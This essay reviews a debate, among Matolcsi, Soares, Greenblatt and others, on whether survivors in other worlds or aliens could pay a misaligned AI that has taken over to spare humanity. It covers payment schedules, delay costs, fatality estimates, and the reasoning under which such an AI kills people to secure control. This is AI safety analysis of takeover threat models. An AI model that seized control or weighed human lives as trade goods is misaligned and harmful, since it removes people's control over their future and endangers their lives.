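An AI that accepts acausal rewards still has no reason to spare anyone unless somebody elsewhere would reward it enough. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi proposes that if humanity solves alignment and comes to control a large part of the universe, it should spend a small fraction of its wealth rewarding AIs that would have spared humans in worlds where alignment failed. He mostly describes this as a series of tests that the humans who solved alignment run in simulation, but he thinks it is basically the same as acausal trade, and its terms are easier to judge as a trade.

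In return, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people alone. It must also change its own code so that neither it nor any successor will ever harm people. They should be able to live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, with the AI stepping in only as needed to stop them from wiping themselves out. The AI can have the rest of the universe.

Matolcsi's prices depend on how well the AI behaves.

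| What the AI does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Leaves people alone on Earth | 10 planets, minus a deduction in proportion to how many people it killed while taking over |
| Leaves at least some human population permanently alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone physically but keeps running scanned copies of their minds | 2 planets, if the copies have experiences like those of the originals |
| Leaves people alone and also improves life on Earth | 20 planets |

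The improvements must be ones the payers approve of and the people on Earth don't really object to. His examples are ending animal suffering in some way that doesn't bother humans much, and a simulated afterlife for those who consent to it. The AI may use its planets as it likes, except to torture sentient beings.

Soares argued that bargaining with an AI was hopeless partly because nobody knows how to specify what humanity really wants. Matolcsi replies that he is asking for less than the best possible future, and that the AI only has to predict what would earn the payment, much as it predicted during training what human raters would reward. This prediction is harder because the AI has never dealt with the payers, but "leave them alone" is a much simpler request than "give them what they would ideally want".

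### Why he asks for one planet

Agents in the worlds where alignment succeeded would soon run out of resources if they asked for more. In the earlier example, where alignment succeeds in 10% of worlds and prediction is perfect, they must offer more than nine times whatever they ask each AI to give up. If the reachable universe is the same size everywhere, asking for half of it would require offering more than four and a half universes. Even if they gave away everything they owned, they could obtain at most a ninth of each universe where alignment failed.

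Soares at first objected in the comments that an AI would do better by taking the universe in front of it than by accepting a reward in a small fraction of reality. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that the AI could take that universe anyway and would only have to leave humans one planet's worth of resources. Soares agreed that this changed the calculation and withdrew the objection, though he still doubted that those offering the reward would have enough resources.

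The trade transfers planets without creating any. In the example, humans give up 10 planets in a tenth of the worlds, an average of 1 planet per world. The AIs give up 1 planet in the other nine tenths, an average of 0.9. On average, the AIs therefore gain 0.1 planets and humans lose 0.1. The trade benefits humans only if they value the planets they receive more than the ones they give up.

Many people in worlds where alignment succeeded would make this trade, because each additional spare planet matters less to them than the one before. If someone values saving the people on one Earth as much as 1,000 spare planets, they give up the equivalent of 1 planet on average and gain the equivalent of 900. The AI also gains a little.

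A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being wherever it occurs, would see the offer only as a loss of 0.1 planets. Matolcsi says he is making the offer because part of him doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed, and that his more utilitarian side has no interest in it.

### The cost of delay

An AI that spares humanity may lose more from a delayed start into space than from giving up the Earth. If the fastest way to expand is to turn the whole planet into a factory for probes, an AI that leaves people alone has to start later, and some of the universe moves out of reach while it waits.

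Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the universe can still be reached from Earth and how fast that region is shrinking. On the standard cosmological model, the expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies are steadily moving out of reach. Light leaving Earth now can eventually reach galaxies currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, and its volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, which Ord puts at 3 galaxies. In about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our own group will remain within reach.

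Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars a second. If each star has one planet worth using, a payment of 10 planets would make up for about a thousandth of a second of delay. The payments in the table are therefore far too low for any AI that cares about the lost galaxies. Matolcsi recognises this problem and says the payers should find out how much such an AI expects to lose and promise it significantly more.

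The loss is a tiny share of the whole, though. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of range, and waiting 100 million years about 2%. He concludes that a civilization should accept a year's delay if it improves the speed of its spacecraft, or its chance of surviving until launch, by even one part in 5 billion. These proportions hold for travel at 2% of the speed of light or faster.

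The same reasoning applies to an AI. Before it sends probes to places where it might lose control of them, it has good reason to make sure they will keep its goals, which is its own version of the alignment problem. Matolcsi suggests that if this takes a year anyway, the AI could spend the year building its industry on Mars, and it would give up little extra by sparing people.

An AI would lose more by delaying if other civilizations were expanding towards us, because they would take whatever it didn't claim in time. Matolcsi argues that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common than that, one of them would already have conquered the Earth. He infers that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of what it could reach. That estimate is a little low. If rivals at that distance on every side were advancing as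 fast as the AI, they would meet it halfway, and a year's delay would lose it about three parts in 100 million of its volume, which is still a very small fraction.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Greenblatt published in September 2025, gives a lower estimate. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. The amount also depends on what the AI has to preserve. Keeping people alive in a shelter while the oceans boil takes fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and keeping only digital copies of them might take about a trillionth of the total. Matolcsi's full figure is for the most demanding of these options, with people living freely on an intact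 Earth.

The next table uses these costs and the condition for sparing, *m* × *s* × *R* > *c*, to show what share of its reachable universe each paying world would have to give up if prediction were perfect. With a sensitivity of one half, every share would double.

| Cost to the AI | If alignment succeeds in 50% of worlds | In 10% | In 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month's delay, no rivals | 1 part in 60 billion | 1 in 6.7 billion | 1 in 610 million |
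| A year's delay, no rivals | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 560 million | 1 in 51 million |
| A year's delay, rivals expanding (Matolcsi's bound) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 1 million |

A civilization would have enough resources for any of these. But the table assumes an AI that is willing to wait. Greenblatt notes that an AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered far more to it than the galaxies lost in that month. Or several AIs might be racing to expand and unable to agree on a pause. One that slowed down to keep people alive could then lose a large share of what it would otherwise have won.

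One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe is still a galaxy or more, and that an AI with a mild preference for a world with humans in it might well prefer to keep the galaxy. The commenter compared this to a shopper who likes peaches much more than apples and so buys only peaches, rather than setting aside 1% of the shopping for apples. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to spend about a billionth of one's resources on something, however much that turned out to be, and that many humans care about things in this way.

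This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes the AI will be slightly kind. It matters less for a trade, because the AI doesn't have to like humans at all if it expects more than a galaxy's worth in return for the galaxy it gives up. The problem then falls on its trading partners, who have to give up whole galaxies rather than a few planets.

### Living humans as a danger to the AI

People who remain alive can also cause trouble, and a critic in the comments on Matolcsi's proposal argued that this risk would be a large part of what the AI loses by sparing them. If the AI delayed its expansion for a year to keep the Earth habitable, someone could build a hostile AI during that year, an asteroid could hit, or something else could deprive the first AI of power. The critic thought the AI might instead scan people's brains quickly and revive them some years later.

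Matolcsi agrees that the AI may be very violent until it is secure enough to stop anyone from building a rival. He sees little reason for it to keep killing after that. He doubts that hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important step in taking over the world.

The deal can do very little about deaths before that point. The AI could win about 20 billion galaxies, or 2 × 10^21 planets if each galaxy has 100 billion stars and each star has one planet. A payment of ten planets is one part in 2 × 10^20 of that, so the AI would do better to give it up and kill a billion people if that made its victory even slightly more likely. A far larger payment, one ten-millionth of the universe, would still not deter any killing that improved the AI's chances by more than one in ten million. Matolcsi says much the same without the arithmetic. He expects that the AI would not bomb Papua New Guinea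 for no reason, but that his proposal wouldn't stop it from bombing the United States if that brought it closer to control.

It is uncertain whether mass killing would help an AI take over. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. Once it had enough robots, it could make the rest of its plan much simpler by releasing an engineered virus. Greenblatt answered that if an AI was gaining power gradually, killing people early might provoke a stronger response, and it might have no need to kill them later. He added that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Others objected that coup leaders, unlike an AI, want a population to rule.

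Taking both dangers into account, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion alone at 15%, based on guesses that the AIs would be about 85% likely to have at least a small motive for keeping people alive and that such a motive would be enough about 80% of the time. These guesses are loose, and the motives include the AI's own preferences and ordinary trade with aliens as well as acausal payments, so they are weak evidence of how much the acausal payments contribute. One reader who considered the motives separately gave acausal trade with successful human branches about a 1% chance of being the reason that an AI spared people.

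### Whether the winners would pay

People facing a possible AI takeover have an obvious interest in this deal, but they may lose it once they have safely survived. Matolcsi worries about being alive with all his friends a million years from now and having to spend ten planets on a strange trade that his "enlightened" utilitarian friends consider a waste. He wanted to commit in advance so that his later self would feel obliged to pay.

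Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, advised him not to, because acausal trade could turn out to be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands. He thought people should promise only to consider the argument carefully later and pay if it still seemed good. Matolcsi acknowledged the danger but feared that a future self with nothing at stake would think carefully and decide that he was a total utilitarian after all.

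Another commenter doubted that a commitment was possible, because nothing people do today could bind them after such a transformation. The commenter compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that it depends on the size of the promise. He thinks the adult would usually keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of the fortune on action figures, which would be $10 for a billionaire.

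A weakness in the comparison came up in the replies. A billionaire hardly notices $10 because one person quickly runs out of important things to spend money on. Future utilitarians would use their resources directly for what they ultimately value, and for them the last galaxy would do as much good as the first. A hundred-millionth of the reachable universe is about 200 galaxies, which is a lot to give up to keep a promise one no longer agrees with.

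How much the promise matters depends on why the winners would pay. Some care about people in other worlds for those people's sake. They would care just as much once their own survival was certain, so they need only a decision theory on which paying helps, not a promise. Others care mainly about themselves and the people they know. Before the outcome is clear, they have a selfish reason to want everyone to pay, just as people buy fire insurance before they know whose house will burn. Once they have won, that reason is gone, and only an updateless disposition or a binding contract would make them pay.

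Contracts of this kind may become easier to make. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a possible future in which societies prepare for binding, high-stakes deals before an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress. People who can tolerate risk insure the wealth of people who can't, and AI systems help the parties commit to these deals and enforce them. These deals are among people in one world, but someone could use the same tools to set aside part of a future fortune for AIs in other worlds. The tools would also make it harder to back out if the trade turned out to be a mistake, which was Shlegeris's concern.

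The AI doesn't have to be certain of payment, since a larger reward can make up for some doubt. After taking over the Earth, it would have plenty of evidence of how people treat inconvenient promises, so it wouldn't have to default to a 50% chance of payment, as one commenter thought an AI with no information would. A reader of Redwood Research's blog similarly suggested that if our civilization breaks its promises to its early AIs, that is evidence that similar civilizations break theirs too, but the reader wasn't sure this would affect trade between universes.

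Soares expected people in worlds where alignment succeeded to have better uses for their planets. He thinks one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so even a fair exchange would be a loss. Matolcsi answers that not everyone has to agree. Many people already think saving an Earth is obviously worth giving up a few spare planets, and they could use their own shares to do it. He doesn't think a future would be very good if nobody held this view or nobody was allowed to act on it.

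He suggests a way to estimate how many people it would take. If the 8 billion people now alive divided the reachable universe equally, 80 of them would own a hundred-millionth of it. If alignment succeeds in half of worlds and prediction is perfect, their shares would be enough to compensate for a year's delay, even with rivals expanding. At a success rate of 10% it would take 720 people, and at 1% it would take about 7,900, or 792,000 people giving 1% of their shares each.

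An equal division is an optimistic assumption, because if a few people or a single institution ended up controlling everything, the outcome would depend on what they wanted. Still, the minority only needs to be very small, and after the discussion Matolcsi said he would be part of it. He dropped the idea of a strict commitment and made a looser promise. He said that if he lives to see humanity win, he will remember how frightening the time before was. As long as nobody has found a serious reason against the scheme, he will then argue for it and, if necessary, spend a significant fraction of his own resources on it.

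Matolcsi also accuses some of his opponents of inconsistency. Soares and Yudkowsky tell people that AI will probably kill their children. He says that if they would refuse to spend a billionth of humanity's future resources to prevent this, they should admit that they mainly care about the long-term potential of the universe, and stop talking about the children. He doesn't object to utilitarians who say openly that this potential is their priority.

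### Recreating people instead

Civilizations that solved alignment could instead recreate the lost Earths themselves. The critic who had raised the danger of living humans asked why anyone would pay distant AIs for an Earth when they could recreate one at home, in simulation or physically, as a sort of reserve. Another commenter proposed that aligned AIs simulate many possible worlds, find people about to die, and bring them into the real world to live.

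In the 10% example, recreation yields slightly more Earths than the trade for the same resources. Ten planets in each successful world could hold ten recreated Earths, an average of one per world across all worlds. Using those planets for the trade would save an average of 0.9 Earths per world, assuming perfect prediction and no loss from delay. The gap would be much wider with simulated Earths, because a planet's worth of computers could run a great many of them.

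The trade therefore appeals only to people who think that saving someone is better than making an equally happy copy after they have died. One commenter doubted that this preference was coherent for anybody who believed in many worlds. Wanting human civilization to continue somewhere gives the winners no reason to rescue each lost world separately, because it already continues in the worlds where alignment succeeded. If they want more Earths, they should make more instead of rescuing the lost ones.

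Matolcsi conceded that this was probably right and said such arguments had made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism. But he thinks of his moral views as a parliament, and the faction that wants real people to go on living still holds far more than one seat in a hundred million. He also expects every moral theory to become somewhat incoherent when pushed far enough. Most people distinguish between preventing a death and replacing the dead person, and the trade needs only a few of them to keep doing so after becoming very rich.

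### What the trade adds to humanity's prospects

The critic mainly objected that none of this is a reason to be more optimistic about alignment. If humanity doesn't succeed in any world, nobody can make the trade. If it succeeds in some, it can trade part of what it has there for an Earth in worlds where it fails. The critic called such arguments "force-multipliers" because these trades can spread the benefits of success but can't produce it. Even with them, a world where humans keep everything is still better than one where they keep only a planet.

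In the example, trading leaves humans with 0.1 fewer planets on average. They gain a planet full of living people in nine worlds out of ten, in exchange for giving up planets in the tenth.

Matolcsi doesn't dispute any of that. He was arguing against a different claim, that an AI which takes over will almost certainly kill everyone, and he thinks most readers took Soares's 2022 essay to mean that decision theory offers no hope of survival. Whether a civilization elsewhere has given up resources to save them matters a great deal to people in a world where alignment failed, even if humanity as a whole owns slightly less as a result.

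The critic replied that winners with enough resources could pay to make almost any prediction about AI come true, including a prediction that progress will be slow. The critic thought it would be misleading to tell people that the AI will leave them alone when humanity would have lost its future and given up something of equal value elsewhere to keep them alive. Others in the discussion preferred to say that a takeover would end humanity's control over its future and very likely kill billions of people.

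The two sides disagree less about what to do now. Matolcsi still wants to prevent a takeover by ordinary means, because he thinks keeping only the Earth would be a huge tragedy. The critic would want as much control over the future as possible even if the trade works, since humans can bargain only with what they control in the worlds where they succeed.

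## Whether the paying worlds are numerous and rich enough

The trade depends heavily on *m*, the total measure of the worlds that pay divided by the total measure of the worlds lost to a misaligned AI. In the examples so far, alignment succeeds in half, 10%, or 1% of all worlds. Soares thinks the real share could be so small that humanity's successful branches couldn't buy each lost branch a single star, even if they offered everything they owned.

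### A 20% chance is not 20% of branches

Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of solving alignment might mean that one Everett branch in five will solve it. Or they might be unsure whether alignment is easy enough that nearly every branch succeeds or so far beyond present civilization that nearly every branch fails. Soares leans towards this second reading. In comments that Matolcsi quotes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he guesses that the outcome from humanity's present position is "grossly overdetermined", though he doesn't know which way.

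Suppose a person assigns a 20% probability to the easy world, where all but one branch in a million succeeds, and 80% to the hard world, where only one in a trillion does. Averaged over both, 20% of branches succeed. But almost any AI that takes over will be in the hard world, where *m* is about one in a trillion. If the hard world is the real one, nobody from the easy world exists to reward the AI for sparing its creators.

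An updateless AI would make this calculation using its original probabilities. If those were the same 20% and 80%, it would count the easy world's payments at nearly their full weight, and *m* would in effect be about 1/4. One commenter argued on these grounds that the relevant number is humanity's chance of success as estimated beforehand. Soares's distinction therefore most weakens the case for sparing the AI's creators when the AI cares only about worlds that exist.

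### The price of a star

To show how quickly the share of successful branches shrinks, Soares supposed that humanity was 75 quantum coincidences away from success, each with even odds. Each coincidence halves that share, leaving 2^−75, or about 2.6 × 10^−23. If the AI values matter in proportion to its quantity, survivors who gave up their whole universe could offer each branch where humanity failed only that fraction of a universe. Soares says they would struggle to trade for even one star.

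Seventy-five coincidences correspond only roughly to one star. Soares had earlier estimated that a star system is about 10^−24 of the reachable resources, which corresponds to nearly 80 coincidences. On that figure, the survivors could offer enough for 26 stars. If the reachable universe holds 2 × 10^21 stars, as the previous section assumed, they could offer enough for only about a twentieth of a star, and the threshold is nearer 71 coincidences. The dispute doesn't depend on which figure is right.

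Soares derived the number 75 from the price of a star, not from any fact about AI or history, and he did not mean it as an estimate of how close humanity is to success. We can use it to test any past date by asking whether 75 well-chosen quantum events after that date could have led the same civilization to solve alignment.

A star or a planet is also the least the AI might have to give up. It loses far more from delay, so the trade fails long before the odds reach 2^−75. The table gives the smallest *m* at which the paying worlds could compensate the AI, assuming perfect prediction. The last column assumes they give one ten-millionth of their resources, which Matolcsi thinks people would readily do.

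| Cost to the AI | Smallest *m* if payers give everything | The same, in even-odds coincidences | Smallest *m* if they give one ten-millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planet | 1 in 2 × 10^21 | 71 | 1 in 200 trillion |
| A month's delay, no rivals | 1 in 60 billion | 36 | 1 in 6,000 |
| A year's delay, no rivals | 1 in 5 billion | 32 | 1 in 500 |
| A year's delay, rivals expanding (Matolcsi's bound) | 1 in 100 million | 27 | 1 in 10 |

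If one branch in a billion succeeded, the survivors could easily offer enough to secure a planet in every lost branch. But they would need a fifth of what they had to make up for a year's delay, and ten times more than they had if rivals were expanding. Matolcsi and Greenblatt both grant that the trade becomes difficult at odds like these. Soares could therefore be wrong by 40 coincidences and still be right that nobody can offer enough for people to go on living on an intact Earth.

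### When the branches split

Matolcsi would count branches that split from ours in the past as well as those that split off from now on. A branch that split off 200 years ago would count if its people are similar enough to us that his writing the proposal is evidence that someone there would write it too. Over 200 years, quantum events change who is born, who governs and what they decide.

He doubts that the outcome is fixed even over five years. A nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt chip production, or El Salvador's president might be persuaded to legalize experiments with designer babies. Events like these could affect whether alignment gets solved, and they don't depend on how hard the underlying computer science is.

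Soares said that survivors who were literally the same people as us would have to branch off at the "last minute". Matolcsi at first took this to mean the last sixty seconds, but Soares meant whatever date was late enough for the survivors to count as us.

Matolcsi then asked why Soares worked on AI safety at all if the outcome was so nearly fixed. Quantum fluctuations determined which child Soares's parents conceived, so if all such fluctuations over the past 50 years could change the chance of success by no more than 2^−75, his life's work can't change it by more than that either. He would then do more good by buying malaria bednets.

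Greenblatt supposes that Soares believes the risk of an AI takeover would be one in ten billion higher if Soares had never been born. His birth depended on roughly one bit of quantum randomness about 35 years ago (Greenblatt was guessing his age), so one bit can change the risk by that much. Over the past ten years, perhaps ten bits could have spared him an illness and given him an extra week of work. By the same reasoning, that week would lower the risk by about one in ten trillion. Both figures are far larger than 2^−75.

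Soares answered that a person in a deterministic universe who didn't know whether that universe would survive would have no reason to give up just because the answer was already settled. His work matters in the worlds where the outcome depends on it, and those worlds motivate him even if most of the others can't be saved.

This answer seems right. Greenblatt's figure of one in ten billion is an average over everything Soares is unsure about, as Greenblatt partly acknowledged, and all of it could come from worlds where the outcome is close. We can infer little from it about how many branches survive in a world where the outcome is not close, and an AI that has taken over is probably in such a world. But Greenblatt's argument does show that anyone who expects safety work to make a difference must give some weight to worlds in which *m* is not tiny.

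Under this questioning, Soares said the answer depends on when the worlds split. He thinks people who have already heard "the thunder of the self-replicating factories" are almost certainly more than 75 quantum events from rescue. If the split came 50 years ago, he thinks 75 events would very likely be enough, because they could produce a largely different population. For a split in 2024, when he was writing, his best guess was that a doomed Earth would need more than 75, but he had not thought about it much and expected that arguments could change his mind. He places the points of no return weeks, months or years before the end, not decades.

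### Close relatives and distant ones

An earlier split gives more survivors, but they are less like us, which Soares thinks is the central difficulty. The people with the strongest motive to rescue a lost branch are those who remember being in it, and nearly all of them die with it. Survivors whose history diverged from ours long ago may not care about us in particular, and they have many more lost populations to consider.

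How quickly people's concern for other branches fades after a split depends on psychology. Soares had a friend who tossed a quantum coin to decide who would get a treat, lost, and was sad that somebody else would be eating it. If people disown other branches that easily, few will give up resources to insure them. Greenblatt expects people to care more. Many people alive now are over 50, so they also exist in branches that split off 35 years ago, and they would care about other versions of themselves and their children. He guesses that 35 years of separation would reduce this concern at most tenfold. That reduction would matter little if going back 35 years makes the share of surviving branches a million times larger.

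Matolcsi pointed out that an earlier split creates more populations to save but also more survivors to save them, so only the ratio between the two matters. Soares himself described how the survivors could divide the work. If one branch in a billion succeeds, each successful branch can toss 30 quantum coins to pick one lost branch out of about a billion, and together they will cover all the lost branches. If each devotes a millionth of its universe to the branch it picks, an AI in a lost branch can expect 10^−15 of a universe for sparing its creators. That is about two million planets, far more than the Earth is worth to the AI but less than a ten-thousandth of what it loses by a month's delay.

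Soares also objected that survivors could not tell populations that really died from ones that never existed, but he later withdrew this objection. He still estimates that few branches survive if ours fails. To find one that does, he thinks one would have to go back at least a generation and rely on changes in the weather to produce an unusually capable set of people. He doubts that even 1% of all the branches since about 12,000 years ago would survive.

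### Insuring with other species

Other species could also pay to rescue humans. Greenblatt suggested that many evolved species, each unsure whether it will keep control of its own AI, could agree that those that keep control will pay to rescue those that lose it.

His example has three planets, each with an independent 50% chance of an AI takeover. Their inhabitants badly want to live and would give up to a thousandth of their future resources for it. An agreement would cut each species' chance of dying from one in two to one in eight, because a species would then die only if AIs took over all three planets.

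The benefit comes entirely from the independence of the planets' outcomes. If the same facts about alignment decide the outcome on all three, the planets succeed or fail together, and each still dies half the time. Soares thinks there is a decent chance that real failures are this closely linked. In that case, a much more competent civilization could solve alignment, but neither we nor any species resembling us is close to solving it. The pool would then be little better than one made up of other human histories.

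Soares also doubts that capable species would join such an insurance agreement, just as people wouldn't share a cancer policy with a lifelong smoker who already has a throat tumour. Greenblatt replied that they might have signed at the age of ten, before anyone had smoked. Soares objects that this works only if the members don't first find out how competent they are. He adds that a mature civilization would have better uses for its insurance budget. If it once had a small group of rogues who might have launched an AI too early, it could work out what that AI would have wanted and offer it a deal directly.

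Greenblatt replied that a pool could consist only of civilizations that look about as competent as ours, so nobody would have to trick a more capable species into joining. Even Soares thinks such a civilization has some chance of success. Greenblatt considered the worst tenth of possibilities, in which our own world loses control and the facts about alignment are bad, and argued that more than 0.1% of these civilizations should still keep control. If so, *m* is at least about one in a thousand. The survivors would have to give up one part in 5 million of their resources to cover a year's delay for every member that failed, or one part in 100,000 if rivals were expanding. They could spare either amount, so the pool works unless failures are much more correlated than Greenblatt believes.

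Whether members help out of self-interest or kindness also matters. If half the expected members of a trading network turn out not to exist, half the help disappears with them. Self-interested members then give less too, because they get half as much in return for taking part. If they cut their contributions in proportion, only a quarter of the original help is left. Stuart Armstrong calls this effect a "double decrease". Members who would rescue strangers without hope of return have no reason to cut back.

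Greenblatt relies more on this second group. He conservatively guesses that evolved life controls 1% of the multiverse by measure and spends a millionth of its resources on saving other species. That comes to one part in 100 million of a universe, which is 50 times the loss from a year's delay without rivals and equal to Matolcsi's bound on that loss with rivals. He thinks kindness is more likely than insurance to save people. His "wild guess" is a 35% chance that insurance makes a difference at all, or 20% for someone as pessimistic about alignment as Soares.

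### Choosing a strategy at random

If similar civilizations fail together because they all make the same mistake, they could try varying their strategies. A LessWrong post in May 2025, prompted by Matolcsi's argument, discussed whether each planet should pick its strategy at random so that at least a few survive to rescue the rest. In the post's example, humanity draws a quantum random number on a date fixed in advance. If the number lands in the top 5%, everyone adopts the very pessimistic strategy of Yudkowsky, Soares and their institute, MIRI. People at AI labs would then quit if MIRI told them their work was making things worse.

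One reply to an earlier proposal of this kind, *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, was that there are so many branches that some will very likely survive anyway. That is a good answer if the aim is to have at least one survivor, but the trade needs a reasonable share of branches to survive, and randomizing could change that share enormously. Suppose the usual strategy fails in all but one branch in a trillion and the pessimistic one always works. Randomizing then raises *m* from one in a trillion to 1 in 19. By the table above, paying worlds could then make up for a year's delay by giving one ten-millionth of their resources, unless rivals were expanding.

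The plan helps only if someone has a strategy that works where the usual one fails, and if billions of people obey a random number. A world able to coordinate that well might do better to choose the safer strategy. If the usual strategy was the better one, randomizing loses some of the branches that would have succeeded. The post's author concedes that a total utilitarian could object to this, because the plan raises the chance of having some survivors but lowers the expected number of happy lives. If there is only one world, choosing its strategy at random is just a gamble.

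### Other bidders

Agents who have never heard of humanity may also want to influence what the AI does with the Earth. Soares imagines an AI in another doomed branch that would turn its last two planets into paperclips if this AI turned its last planet into staples. Agents who want humanity spared would have to offer this AI more than that.

Matolcsi thinks people in other worlds could usually outbid AIs that want our planet for its matter, because the people want something that is already here. A person might give a whole galaxy to save the Earth, whereas an AI that values all matter equally won't give more for a planet than it is worth as raw material. Two such AIs can't both gain from a plain swap. Suppose a staple-maker in another universe offers a paperclip-maker in ours two of its planets for one here. The staple-maker gains only if the one planet carries more measure than the two,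 and the paperclip-maker gains only if it carries less. Both can gain only if one of them values each extra planet less than the last, or if one universe is better suited to making a particular product. Bids like the one Soares describes are possible, but they should be rarer than one would expect from the number of AIs.

The paying worlds might also have to spread their resources over too many kinds of AI. Soares noted that if 1% of branches survive, the other 99% don't all make paperclips; perhaps 1% make paperclips, another 1% make giant gold obelisks, and so on. A commenter calculated that if it takes 100 bits to describe an AI's goals, there are more possible AIs than any universe could pay. Matolcsi answered that no single world has to pay them all. Each paying world can use a quantum lottery to pick one kind of AI, giving each kind the same odds it has of taking over. An AI with a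 2^−100 share of the lost worlds then gets paid in a 2^−100 share of the paying worlds, so the ratio of cost to reward stays the same.

Civilizations descended from other species could have far more measure than human ones. One commenter imagined that the ancient relatives of crocodiles had a 20% chance of producing a civilization with an aligned AI, while the humane version of our own history arose in only 0.01% of branches. An AI looking for rich trading partners might then consider the crocodiles' wishes first. Matolcsi doubts they would ask for much, because no crocodile ever feared losing its family to an AI and resolved to do something about it. Even if they did, their requests need not conflict with ours, since a trading partner that wanted crocodiles to survive on Earth would be asking for some of the same things humans need, such as oceans that don't boil.

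### Sale to local aliens

Soares had argued from the start that the most plausible rescue would come from aliens in our own universe. An AI expanding from Earth may meet aliens expanding towards it. If it has kept scans of its creators' brains, it can sell them, and aliens who care about extinct species may give it a star in exchange.

He argued that a more complicated plan, which came up in his debate with Matolcsi, amounts to the same sale. Suppose advanced aliens hide from a young AI, watch whether it gives its creators a star, and pay it two stars if it does. The AI ends up one star ahead, and its creators have one to live on. The aliens could get the same result without hiding, by buying the creators from the AI for one star and giving the creators a second star.

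Selling the scans to aliens avoids most of the difficulties of trade between worlds. The aliens can inspect the scans and compensate the AI on delivery, so even an AI that follows causal decision theory has reason to store them. Its decision depends on how likely it is to meet a buyer, not on how many branches succeed. If storing the scans uses a ten-thousandth of a star and a buyer would give a whole star for them, the AI can expect to profit as long as its chance of meeting a buyer is above one in 10,000.

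But selling scans protects people much less. The scans remain just as usable after the people are dead, so the AI can kill everyone and still have something to sell. It would leave the Earth intact only if it expected buyers to pay enough extra for living people to make up for the delay.

The buyers' motives matter too, and Soares prefers to think in terms of a sale because it draws attention to them. Some aliens might give humans a pleasant life out of sympathy. Others might want human minds for their own purposes, or change them to suit alien tastes. Greenblatt noted that scans can be copied for free, so several buyers could have them. A kind buyer therefore doesn't have to outbid a cruel one, but the kind buyer's purchase doesn't stop the cruel one from getting a copy.

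Matolcsi and Soares settled part of their disagreement in private. Matolcsi had offered a $100 bet, to be decided by judges they both trusted. While they were working out the terms, Soares gave up his argument that distant payers could not pick out the right AIs. He also conceded that some aliens would pay because they were party to an agreement, and that the share of aliens who would do so was "not vanishingly small".

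He still thought that all these schemes amount to a sale to local aliens, and he still expected the outcome to be strange rather than nice. He observed that people who say they would rescue aliens killed by an AI don't usually make this conditional on whether those aliens would have done the same for them. This looked to him like kindness rather than a contract, and he saw no assurance that other species' impulses would be as kind. Matolcsi still favoured simulations as a way to reach AIs that find no friendly aliens within range.

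## Whether distant agents can predict a superintelligence's policy

Aliens who buy scans of a lost population can inspect what they are paying for. Agents in another world can inspect nothing, so their reward influences an AI only if they can work out what that AI would do. Dividing both sides of the condition *m* × *s* × *R* > *c* by *m* × *R* shows how high the sensitivity, *s*, must be:

*s* > *c* / (*m* × *R*).

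Suppose alignment succeeds in 10% of worlds, so that *m* is 1/9, and each world that trades offers 100 planets in exchange for one. Then *s* must be above 0.09. If agents in those worlds recognize both kinds of AI equally well, they are right (1 + *s*)/2 of the time, so the threshold is just over 54.5%. Suppose instead that alignment succeeds in only one world in a billion, but each offers a trillion planets, about one two-billionth of the reachable universe. Then *m* × *R* is 1,000 planets, and *s* only has to be above 0.001. The agents need to be right just over 50.05% of the time, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

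Predictions must be much more accurate if sparing people delays the AI by a year. By Ord's figures, that delay would lose it about 400 billion planets even without rivals. If one branch in a billion succeeds and the survivors offer half of what they own, *s* must be above 0.4, which means the survivors must predict the AI's policy correctly more than 70% of the time.

Agents who reward AIs for sparing their creators can miss most of the AIs that deserve a reward. Suppose they reward 10% of the AIs that would spare their creators and 0.1% of those that would not. Then *s*, the difference between the two rates, is 0.099, which is enough in the 100-planet case. They could also make each reward ten times larger, for the same total, than if they recognized every AI that would spare its creators. In general, let *t* be the chance that they reward an AI that would spare its creators, *f* the chance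 that they reward one that would kill them, and *B* the average amount they give per AI that would spare its creators, counting those they miss. The reward *R* is then *B*/*t*, and *s* × *R* equals *B* × (1 − *f*/*t*). The incentive disappears only as *f* approaches *t*, when AIs that would kill their creators are rewarded about as often as those that would spare them.

### Rewarding a whole class

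An AI's choice barely affects its reward if distant agents know how a class of AIs tends to behave but can't tell its members apart. Suppose a class has 1,000 members, and the agents give each one 100 planets multiplied by the share of the class that spares its creators. If 900 would spare them, every member gets 90 planets, including the 100 that kill their creators. A member that switches from sparing to killing changes the share by only 1/1,000, so it loses a tenth of a planet in reward and gains a whole planet by killing. Every member therefore has a reason to kill and let the others earn the reward, but if they all do, none of them gets any.

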